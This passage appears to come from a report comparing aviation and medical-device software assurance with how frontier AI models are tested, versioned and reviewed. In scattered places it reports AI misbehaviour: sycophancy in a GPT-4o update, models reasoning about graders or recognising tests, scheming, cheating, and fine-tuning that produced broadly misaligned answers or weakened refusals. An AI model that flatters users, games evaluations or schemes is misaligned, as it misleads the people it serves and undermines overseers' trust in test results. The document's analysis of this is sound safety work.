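The links in this chain are complete, but the requirements they connect have problems. LLR_002 requires the same traffic detection function to accept a detection range only if it lies between 0.2 and 3,000 meters. The 20 nautical miles required by SRATS_003 is 37,040 meters, so if the two requirements refer to the same quantity, no value satisfies both. Two other low-level requirements cannot be tested because they still contain placeholders. One requires the software to update its record of each aircraft "at least X" times per second, and the other requires its positions to be accurate to within Y meters. The project's trace tool nevertheless showed the design objectives, which include consistency and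 verifiability, as 100 percent fulfilled.

The team did catch a more dangerous gap when they translated the high-level requirements into Alloy, a language for logical models, and had a program search for counterexamples. In one counterexample, the system identified a collision threat but no avoidance maneuver followed, because one requirement didn't specify when to start a maneuver and another didn't specify which threat came first. Both already had trace links. The team rewrote these requirements and added two more.

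The same method may have missed the conflict over range because the two Alloy runs whose output appears in the study used four-bit integers. These cover only −8 to 7, so those runs could not have compared 3,000 meters with 37,040.

### Finding code that no test reaches

Trace links depend on people recording them correctly, but structural coverage gives the developer a partly mechanical check. The developer must write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. As the tests run, a tool records which parts of the program execute. If a part never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the part may be dead code to delete. The developer has to find out which, and can't simply write a test that makes the part run.

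The required test coverage increases with the software level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the drone should start a maneuver if it is tracking another aircraft (A) and either a collision is less than 40 seconds away (B) or the ground station has ordered a maneuver (C). The programmer writes "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

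| Test | A | B | C | Maneuver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions could take as few as 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

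Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage. If the programmer forgot the ground station and wrote "A and B", the program would pass both, and only test 4 would expose the mistake. But MC/DC doesn't catch everything. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", the program would pass all four tests. It would fail only when all three conditions were true, so the drone would do nothing when a collision was close and the ground station was ordering it to move.

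In the collision avoidance project, an early coverage run reached only 62 percent of the statements and 39 percent of the decisions in the maneuver selection file. Part of the shortfall came from untested support functions that the code generator had added, including one that checks whether a value is a valid number. Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialized tests to raise coverage, but a Level B applicant would also have to explain what the generated functions were for.

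### From hazard to record in a medical device

Device makers start their chain one step earlier, at the hazard itself. Take a pump that delivers drugs into a vein, with invented figures:

- *Hazard:* an air bubble enters the patient's bloodstream.
- *Risk control:* a sensor detects air in the tube and the pump stops.
- *Software requirement:* the pump stops and sounds an alarm within half a second of detecting a bubble larger than 0.1 milliliters.
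- *Verification record:* a signed report, naming the software version, in which a tester injected bubbles of various sizes and timed the response.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, requires the maker to trace each identified hazard to its analysis, its evaluation, the verified controls and the remaining risk. The record must show that the maker implemented each control and that the control works. For example, a pump could stop as required when its sensor detects a bubble, but still let a dangerous bubble through if the sensor is too far from the patient.

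DO-178C leaves hazards to the aircraft's safety assessment, so a software team can produce a complete trace that includes no hazards. Zrelli and colleagues did analyze hazards, listing 30 ways the drone's software could fail. They give each failure a severity and a recommended fix, but no requirement numbers. For sensor failure, rated 10 out of 10, they recommend two kinds of sensor with automatic switching between them. The corresponding low-level requirement is only to "implement redundancy strategies", so a reader can't tell whether the team adopted the recommendation.

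### The same chain for a system card

AI developers publish documents that resemble a set of requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe at length how each company wants its models to behave. In principle, a developer could link a hazard to a line in such a document, then to the training meant to produce the behavior that line describes, the evaluation that checks for it, and the evaluation's result.

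The biosecurity testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is a fair test case for traceability. The hazard is that the model could help someone evade the screening DNA suppliers use to block orders for dangerous pathogens. In the table, a link is present if published records identify both ends, partial if the reader has to infer the connection, and missing if nothing public connects them.

| Link | Public record | Status |
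|---|---|---|
| Hazard to behavior rule | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological weapons, and the Model Spec rules out helping to make them. The reader has to match them by subject. | Partial |
| Behavior rule to training | OpenAI describes its safety training in general terms, without tying particular data or grading to this rule. | Missing |
| Behavior rule to evaluation | The outside testers at SecureBio asked about evading screening. They built the test around the hazard, not a numbered rule. | Partial |
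| Evaluation to result | With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused. A later one refused every request. | Present |

Without that link, the last result is hard to interpret. The later variant may have learned a general rule against helping with biological weapons, or OpenAI may have trained it on requests that closely resembled the test. A general rule would give some confidence about untested requests, but training on similar requests would give very little. By contrast, when aircraft software passes a test it previously failed, a reviewer can ask to see the changed lines of code.

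OpenAI connects dangerous capabilities to safeguards more firmly. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. This is quite close to the device maker's link from hazard to risk control. It also suits the problem, since engineers can specify and test a filter or an access rule separately from the model.

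Traceability exposes two kinds of fault, requirements with no test and code with no requirement. For OpenAI, the first would be a line of the Model Spec that no evaluation covers. Readers can't easily count such lines because OpenAI organizes its cards by risk and by evaluation, not by line of the specification. The counterpart of the second is a behavior that nobody asked for, such as metagaming, the reasoning about graders that OpenAI found increasing in its models. An aircraft developer would have to justify an unrequested function or delete it, whereas OpenAI could measure metagaming but had no line of code to delete.

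### Why weights have no requirements

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A very small model shows why nobody can assign a requirement to each weight. Let the model have two inputs and compute

output = *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input)

where *a* and *b* are its weights. One requirement is that inputs of 1 and 1 give 10, so *a* + *b* = 10. Many pairs satisfy this, including 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. Another requirement is that inputs of 1 and 2 give 13, so *a* + 2*b* = 13. Now only *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 will do. Both requirements helped to fix both weights, so it makes no sense to ask which requirement the 7 is for.

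Large models have billions of weights, and each training step changes most of them slightly in response to a batch of examples, so no engineer chooses any individual value. As Zietsman observes, the nearest thing to source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. Aviation bodies are therefore writing separate standards for machine learning.

Researchers can sometimes find patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept, as Anthropic did when looking for signs that Mythos 5.2 recognized when it was being tested. They start from a behavior and look for its causes. This is useful for an investigation, but it provides much less than a trace because it doesn't account for the rest of the model.

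In 2017, researchers proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. The tester counts how many neurons, the small units that each combine several inputs into one number, exceed a chosen level on at least one test input. The analogy with code coverage is weak because a few thousand varied pages of text might activate nearly every neuron in a language model without including a single attempt to misuse it. A neuron's effect also depends on which others are active, so activating each one once covers a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. For example, 100 neurons that are either on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, but two inputs could be enough to switch each neuron on once.

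More fundamentally, engineers can trace an unexecuted line of code to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this for a neuron that stays inactive during testing, because it never had a requirement.

Zietsman suggests applying traceability to the text that governs a model, such as the company's standing instructions and usage policy. Those documents stay fixed while the model's answers vary, so a reviewer can check whether each rule has a stated method of verification. He reports that 37 percent of the documents in a companion study fell below a quality threshold, though the threshold comes from a framework he promotes. Better instructions would be useful, and testers could derive tests from them, but even a complete set is not evidence that the model follows it.

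### The safety case

A developer that can't trace a model's internals can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Holloway and Graydon point out that a common British definition also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". They reasonably leave those adjectives out, because otherwise a bad safety case would not count as a safety case.

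A safety case starts with a broad claim, which is divided into narrower ones until each has direct evidence. At every division, it includes any assumptions and an explanation of why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one. A trace matrix has no place for that explanation, so it can show that test 212 checks requirement 40 but not why passing the test makes anybody safer.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C and found that the reasoning behind its objectives was often unwritten. For some objectives, they could find no stated reason. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed on which objectives were needed but not on why, and agreed even less on why an objective applied at one software level and not another.

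Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry and spread to offshore oil, railways and military aircraft. AI researchers took them up around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." The company acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

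On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. When its staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it guards against misuse and misalignment. Listing these safeguards doesn't show that they are enough. A safety case would require someone to explain in writing why the safeguards and test results justify moving a model to the next stage. A trace from hazard to test can't do this for a neural network. How much a safety case achieves will depend on whether a weak argument can stop a model from advancing.

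In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with established practice and find that AI developers have adopted the term more than the method. Most of the AI work they review concerns the decision to release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable behavior and argues that it is therefore safe. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because no aircraft crashed during testing. In their view, a proper safety case would begin with the choice of training data and continue until the developer retires the model. They use two example hazards, help with mass-casualty weapons and a model that deceives its developers, and for each they ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

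OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer this objection because they apply to training itself. Another of the three researchers' objections, that frontier AI has no agreed standards for deriving safety requirements from a given hazard, will take longer to answer. Established industries have such standards. An AI developer must first decide how much remaining risk to accept. For example, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in their tests. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit risk reduction argument. In a full safety case, a named person would have to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues regard system cards as a useful start on a hazard log, the running list in which engineers record each hazard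 and what they did about it.

### Paperwork that assumes safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. The contractor had recently finished the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The contractor had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying.

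An AI developer could make the same mistake after a dozen releases without a catastrophe. An author trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a structured argument can make a one-sided selection look thorough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases may have bad effects on how developers think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a properly made safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the beginning of a project. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts much of the criticism. He lists confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and empty paperwork as known weaknesses. He proposes to fix the process, rather than invent new diagrams, by having authors look for ways the system may be unsafe.

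Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a more detailed remedy in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Both were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers. In their method, authors and reviewers attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, the authors must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If the Nimrod's contractor had followed this rule, it could not have called its case finished with so many hazards open. Refuted doubts stay in the file so that later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered the same worry.

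They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change a reviewer's confidence, and whether it would fit the opposite conclusion equally well. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50 percent confident that a model is safe, and a safe model passes a certain test 99 percent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to 91 percent. If an unsafe model can recognize the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 52 percent. To answer the defeater "the model may have recognized the test," the developer would have to work out which of these cases applied.

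Experts disagree about how to organize the arguments against a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby see a role for whole counter-cases that argue the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal in the AI literature, which would have "risk cases" reviewed alongside safety cases. Their reasons are that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history isn't a strong argument against trying risk cases and safety cases together for AI, where the developer usually knows far more than any reviewer and outsiders need the help. Still, neither defeaters nor counter-cases will help much if everyone who writes them wants the model released.

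### Meeting the wrong requirements

Even a perfect trace shows only that a product meets its requirements, which may be wrong, as they were for the 737 MAX. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, every failure of a modern aircraft stems from flaws in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them, not from inadequate verification.

The collision avoidance project has the same limit. If the drone and an approaching airliner close at 650 knots, 20 nautical miles gives the system about 111 seconds to act. That may be enough, but nothing in the chain from SRATS_003 to the tests shows that it is. SRATS_003 also doesn't apply to a glider that doesn't broadcast its position, so the drone could hit one even if its software passed every test of the requirement.

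Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in fields where programmers usually write their own requirements, because the standard relies on systems engineers outside the software team to get them right. Frontier AI is such a field; OpenAI, for example, wrote both the Model Spec and the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Linking every line of both to a passing test would show that a model behaves as OpenAI intended, but not that OpenAI had thought of the hazards in a hospital pharmacy or an air traffic control room. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications for such settings must do the hazard analysis themselves, and that model developers should ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

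## Configuration control and changes after release

Test results describe the tested version. A buyer relying on them has to know whether the version in use is the same and, if not, which results still hold. Configuration control means identifying exactly which version the evidence covers and managing every change to it. It starts from a baseline, which is an approved and recorded version that engineers use to judge later changes.

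### How aviation identifies software

Aircraft software has part numbers, like physical components. A mechanic can't tell two versions of a program apart by looking at the circuit board, so the FAA expects equipment that accepts new software in the field to provide a way to check the part number after loading.

The Software Configuration Index, one of the three documents that always go to the regulator, lists what the part number stands for. CEMILAC's *Software Configuration Index* (2025), a template from India's military airworthiness authority, shows how detailed this list can be. The developer enters the version and checksum of each program, and the name, size and last compilation date of every source file. For the executable code, the developer also identifies the device that holds it and the device's reference on the circuit diagram. The template also covers the changes in each earlier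 version, any components taken from other projects, and step-by-step instructions for building the program, including switch positions on the hardware tools.

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. If the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes, so an inspector can compare two short numbers instead of two large files.

The software that runs on the aircraft depends on the build environment as well as the source code. A different version of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can produce different machine code from the same source. Developers therefore keep a second index, which records the build environment so that someone else could reproduce it years later.

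These records are useful only if the unit on the test bench matches them. An FAA inspector carries out a conformity inspection before a test that counts towards certification. Under the FAA order on software approval, the inspector verifies that the right files came from the controlled library and that the technicians followed the approved instructions for building and loading them. The inspector then checks the part number, version and data integrity in the unit, and compares the test setup with the approved plan. The manufacturer must also control the version of any special software it uses to run the test.

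A baseline also comes with known faults, which developers log in problem reports. A fault that is harmless in one aircraft may be dangerous in another, so before a company reuses older approved software in a new installation, the FAA expects it to review the software's service history and open problem reports, and to plan a fix for anything that could affect safety there.

### Deciding what to test again

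When a developer changes approved software, it writes a change impact analysis to determine which evidence is no longer valid. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes the contents of this analysis. The developer names the released baseline, summarizes the changes, and lists the problem reports they will resolve and any functions they will add. It then considers the software level, the tools, the development processes, the processor, the configuration data, the interfaces, and the requirements, design and code. For each one that applies, it states the effect of the change and the work needed to restore compliance. The analysis has to cover the parts that the change affects, including those that the programmers did not edit.

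The drone in the previous section starts a maneuver when a collision is less than 40 seconds away. If its developer raises this to 45 seconds, a programmer edits one number. Trace links lead from that number to a requirement, to the tests of that requirement, and to any other function that reads the same value, such as a warning on the ground operator's screen. The drone will also maneuver more often, so the safety engineers may want to recheck battery life. But if the analysis shows that the landing gear code doesn't depend on the value, nobody has to retest the landing gear.

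Traceability reduces the retesting needed after a change by showing what the change could affect. An AI developer cannot trace behaviors to particular weights, so after further training an accurate impact analysis would have to list every behavior as possibly affected. The developer would then rerun all the evaluations or explain why it expects some of the old results to hold.

### When a device maker must go back to the FDA

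The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A maker whose device came through the 510(k) route needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. For software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a series of questions:

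| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Probably no new submission |
| Does it only restore the device to the specification last cleared? | Probably no new submission |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing controls don't handle? | Probably a new submission |
| Does it require a new or altered control to prevent serious harm? | Probably a new submission |
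| Could it significantly affect clinical performance related to the intended use? | Probably a new submission |

If none of these leads to a new submission, the maker records its reasoning and keeps it on file.

The rule also covers improvements. A maker that changes its software to get significantly better clinical results will probably have to submit again. If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must submit even when every test goes as expected. The rule applies equally to changes the maker calls "tweaks" or "hot fixes".

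Makers must also compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous version. Suppose the FDA clears a diagnostic program that catches 87 percent of cases, and each of the next six updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point. Each drop looks unimportant on its own, but together they lower the rate to 84 percent, and only a comparison with the cleared version shows the full loss.

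### Approval in advance

This process is awkward for software that its maker expects to retrain regularly. The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a list of future changes along with the original device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize the three parts of a plan:

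- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It says whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The modification protocol sets out, for each change, the data, the retraining method, the tests, the passing levels and the update procedure. It also covers monitoring after release and the conditions for going back to the old version.
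- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Suppose a hospital monitor that predicts emergencies raises six false alarms per patient per day, and the maker's plan allows retraining to reduce them. Under the protocol, the new version must raise no more than four and still catch at least 95 percent of real emergencies. If the retrained version raises three but catches 93 percent of emergencies, the maker can't release it under the plan, even though it meets the target for false alarms. The FDA wants this kind of check because retraining a model for one purpose can damage its performance elsewhere.

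The plan can't extend the device's intended use. In the FDA's examples, the maker of a program that examines skin lesions could use a plan to support more smartphones, provided their cameras met a minimum specification. The maker could not use a plan to add heat imaging or to turn a tool for doctors into a tool for patients.

A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which is illegal. The December 2024 edition of the same FDA guidance mentions seizure and injunction as possible consequences. The FDA's letter authorizing the device cites the plan by title and version number, so the maker can't quietly loosen the passing levels later.

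### What identifies a deployed AI system

The name of a model is a poor substitute for a part number. Two people using "the same model" may get different behavior because at least five things can vary:

| Part of the system | What it does | What a customer can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Contains the weights | Programmers have been able to request dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic. In chat apps, the company chooses the version. |
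| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Customers write their own when they build a product. In chat apps, the company writes it. |
| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests or answers | Usually nothing. Developers describe filters in their cards, normally without version numbers. |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or operate other software | Customers choose them in their own products, within what the vendor offers. |
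| Reasoning setting | Controls how long the model works before answering | Customers can often choose a level. |

Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as changes to its weights. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. The company traced this to outdated instructions that a software update had added upstream of the model. The instructions were active for 16 hours, and xAI said the model itself had not changed.

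Anthropic has told programmers that a dated model snapshot does not change. This promise is useful, but it covers only the weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's server software made Claude's answers worse for some users. One sent requests to servers configured for very long documents and, in the worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In aviation, an engineer would have recorded the servers in the environment index.

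Reasoning settings can change a model's score considerably. When ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the model solved 41 percent of the puzzles at the low setting and 53 percent at the medium one. A preview version of o3 had scored 76 percent four months earlier. The released o3 was a different model with the same name, so a buyer who relied on the preview's score would have expected too much.

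Developers have sometimes been careful to state which version of a model they tested. In the December 2024 card for o1, OpenAI identified the two checkpoints it had evaluated, a near-final one and the release version. It also warned that the numbers for the model in production might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. An aircraft maker couldn't substitute such a warning for a conformity inspection.

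Whether test results apply to the released product is still an open question for current models. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and got opposite results. The later result is reassuring about the product only if the product has the same weights as the later variant, or if OpenAI repeated the test after any further training. A developer could settle the matter by publishing a cryptographic checksum of the model's weights in the system card and giving its testers the same checksum. The checksum would reveal nothing useful about the weights. Customers using a remote service would still have to trust the company to run the version it named, but a government hosting the model on its own computers could check.

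Anthropic's current product names partly serve as a configuration index. Customers can tell from the names Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 which type of safeguards they are getting, but not when Anthropic has adjusted a filter.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, without changing the model's name. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year and already had a system card. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better memory, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

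The new version flattered people. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, including in conversations about mental health. OpenAI tried to correct this behavior on April 27 by editing the system prompt. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery,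 and the company decided to release the update.

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but no test covered that requirement, which is the kind of gap a trace matrix is meant to expose. An impact analysis would have required someone to write down what else the new user feedback signal could affect, though it would have helped only if that person had realized the signal might reward flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. A device maker in the same position would have needed either a new submission or a plan that already covered the new signal.

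Some of OpenAI's configuration control worked. The company had kept the old version and could restore it, and developers who had pinned their products to a dated snapshot never received the update. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and to announce its updates, including subtle ones.

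This failure was easy to catch because it was so visible and millions of people were talking to the model, many of whom posted the results within hours. An update that made a model slightly worse at spotting errors in maintenance records might go unnoticed by its users for months.

### Versions tuned for the military

The Pentagon now uses versions of frontier models that the public can't try. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of these "military-tuned" models. At the time, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models. The newer models include versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

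How much of the public system card applies to a tuned model depends on what the vendor changed. If the vendor changed only the system prompt, the card's results on what the model knows should still be roughly right, though its refusal rates may not be. If the vendor loosened the filters, the card's conclusion about remaining risk no longer applies, because it depended on the original filters. If the vendor trained the model further, the baseline itself has changed and every result about behavior is in doubt.

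Developers rarely describe such changes publicly, but Anthropic did in June 2025, when it announced its Claude Gov models for national security agencies. These models refused less often when working with classified material, and Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. A public system card that reports refusal rates for the ordinary version would be misleading about a version whose refusal rates the developer had deliberately changed.

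A modest amount of training can also have unintended effects. In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On questions selected to bring out the effect, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The retrained model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

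In another version of the training data, the user explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. This result is mildly encouraging for a vendor that trains a model on legitimate military hacking exercises. It also means that a reviewer can't predict the effect of training data from the assistant's answers alone.

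Training on data without any bad examples can weaken safeguards too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests the model carried out rose from around 5 percent to over 30 percent. Both experiments used models that are now old, and vendors may have become better at preserving safety training. Neither gives an estimate for the models the Pentagon uses. But they are good evidence that a vendor should test a tuned version before anyone applies the original model's results to it.

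The tools differ as well. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, doesn't allow users to build agents or connect the model to their inboxes. The official said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. A model with fewer tools can do less damage, so the public card may overstate some risks on GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon later adds agents, the risks will grow even if the model and its name stay the same.

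### Thirty days

One objection is that AI models change too fast for this kind of review. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, counting only its own review time. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that, so a review that began on GPT-6 Astra's release day could have ended after the model was replaced.

In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Michael's account of the break with Anthropic helps explain the goal. He told reporters that relying on any single model, whoever supplied it, had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week.

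Delaying an upgrade can also make users less safe. Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than the next best model in peralice's tests, so an office that waited a year for such an upgrade would have spent that year using a model that cheated more often. The FDA partly recognizes this problem by allowing pure security fixes without a new submission.

Preapproved change plans are the best reply to the objection because they move the slow work earlier. Before the next model exists, a buyer and a vendor can agree on the task, the test data, the passing scores and the conditions for returning to the old model. When the new model arrives, they only have to run the tests. Suppose an office uses a model to summarize maintenance reports and has 3,000 held-out reports for testing. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each summary, ten experts can finish in a little over six working days. If they find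 no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 1,000.

That fits comfortably into 30 days, but testing against a much stricter limit would not. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the same ten experts would need 300,000 reports and about 625 working days. For risks that need such a limit, the buyer would have to rely on other protection, such as a person who approves each action, or keep the older model while the evidence accumulates.

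The FDA's method is harder to borrow when the whole model is replaced with a more capable one. That is a much larger change than the few specific changes to a known product that a device maker lists in its plan, and the FDA might well refuse to include it. A defense buyer could still treat the replacement as a planned change, because the office's task stays the same and the tests measure performance on that task. Those tests would not detect new abilities that the task doesn't require, such as being better at finding flaws in the network the model runs on. The buyer would need separate tests for those abilities and would have to update them as models improve.

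The method also requires a fixed task. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that its software be available for "all lawful purposes". That phrase describes what a customer may do with a model, but nobody can write a test protocol for it. An office that wants both speed and evidence would have to specify each of its uses within that general permission.

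## Who reviews the evidence

A company that gathers the evidence for its own product has money riding on the result, and it tends to miss mistakes that follow from its own assumptions. Regulated industries therefore require independence, meaning checking by someone who did not produce the item checked. How much the checking is worth depends partly on whom the checker answers to. There are roughly four degrees:

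- *Another person on the team* rereads the work. This catches slips, but the checker has the same manager and the same deadline as the author.
- *A separate unit in the company*, such as quality assurance, has its own managers, though everyone still works for the same chief executive.
- *A delegate* draws a salary or fee from the applicant but makes findings on the regulator's behalf. The term for this is delegated review.
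- *The regulator's own staff* work for the government and can refuse permission.

More independent reviewers usually know less about the system they are reviewing. A developer's colleague may know the code in detail, while an FAA engineer may spend only a few days reviewing it.

### Second readers and quality assurance

DO-178C marks some of its objectives "with independence". For verification, this means someone other than the author checks the item, or a tool does an equivalent check. For example, the programmer who writes a function may not also write the test cases for the low-level requirements it implements. For quality assurance, the checker must also have the authority to get faults corrected, which usually means a separate unit.

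DO-178C requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D, according to a common count that matches the standard's own tables. Some guides give 33 for Level A. All the independent objectives at Levels C and D concern quality assurance, so DO-178C allows a programmer at Level C to verify her own code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independence for twelve more, so much of its extra rigor comes from independent checking.

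### Audits and delegates in aviation

The FAA normally audits software in four stages. Reviewers examine the plans before most of the work begins, then the requirements, design and code when roughly half of them exist. They examine the tests when roughly half have run, and the finished package before approval.

The reviewer is often not an FAA employee. LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from a company that sells software testing tools, says that Designated Engineering Representatives "police" the process through these audits. The FAA appoints these engineers individually, and they may work for the manufacturer or as consultants. LDRA offers customers the support of such a representative along with its tools, which suggests how close reviewers and the companies they review can be.

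In 2005 the FAA created a broader arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an authorized company select the people who act for the FAA. Boeing received this authorization in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it.

The case for delegation is largely practical. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to do the work itself, and it would struggle to match the expertise of the manufacturers' specialists. The drawback is a conflict of interest, because the program a delegate delays may be her own employer's largest product.

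The FDA mostly uses its own staff to review evidence for medical devices. They seldom test a device themselves, but they can send inspectors to clinical trial sites. The maker pays the agency a fee regardless of the outcome ($24,335 for a standard 510(k) in fiscal year 2025). The agency negotiates review deadlines with industry as part of the fee program, so industry has some influence over speed. For some lower-risk devices, makers can hire an accredited outside reviewer, but the FDA still makes the final decision.

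### The 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are the best-documented test of delegated review. Boeing designed the MAX as a more efficient version of an existing airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter than the airworthiness rules allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

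MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, when a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force. It could then move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could now set MCAS off in ordinary flight. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Two uncorrected activations could move the tail roughly as far as it could go.

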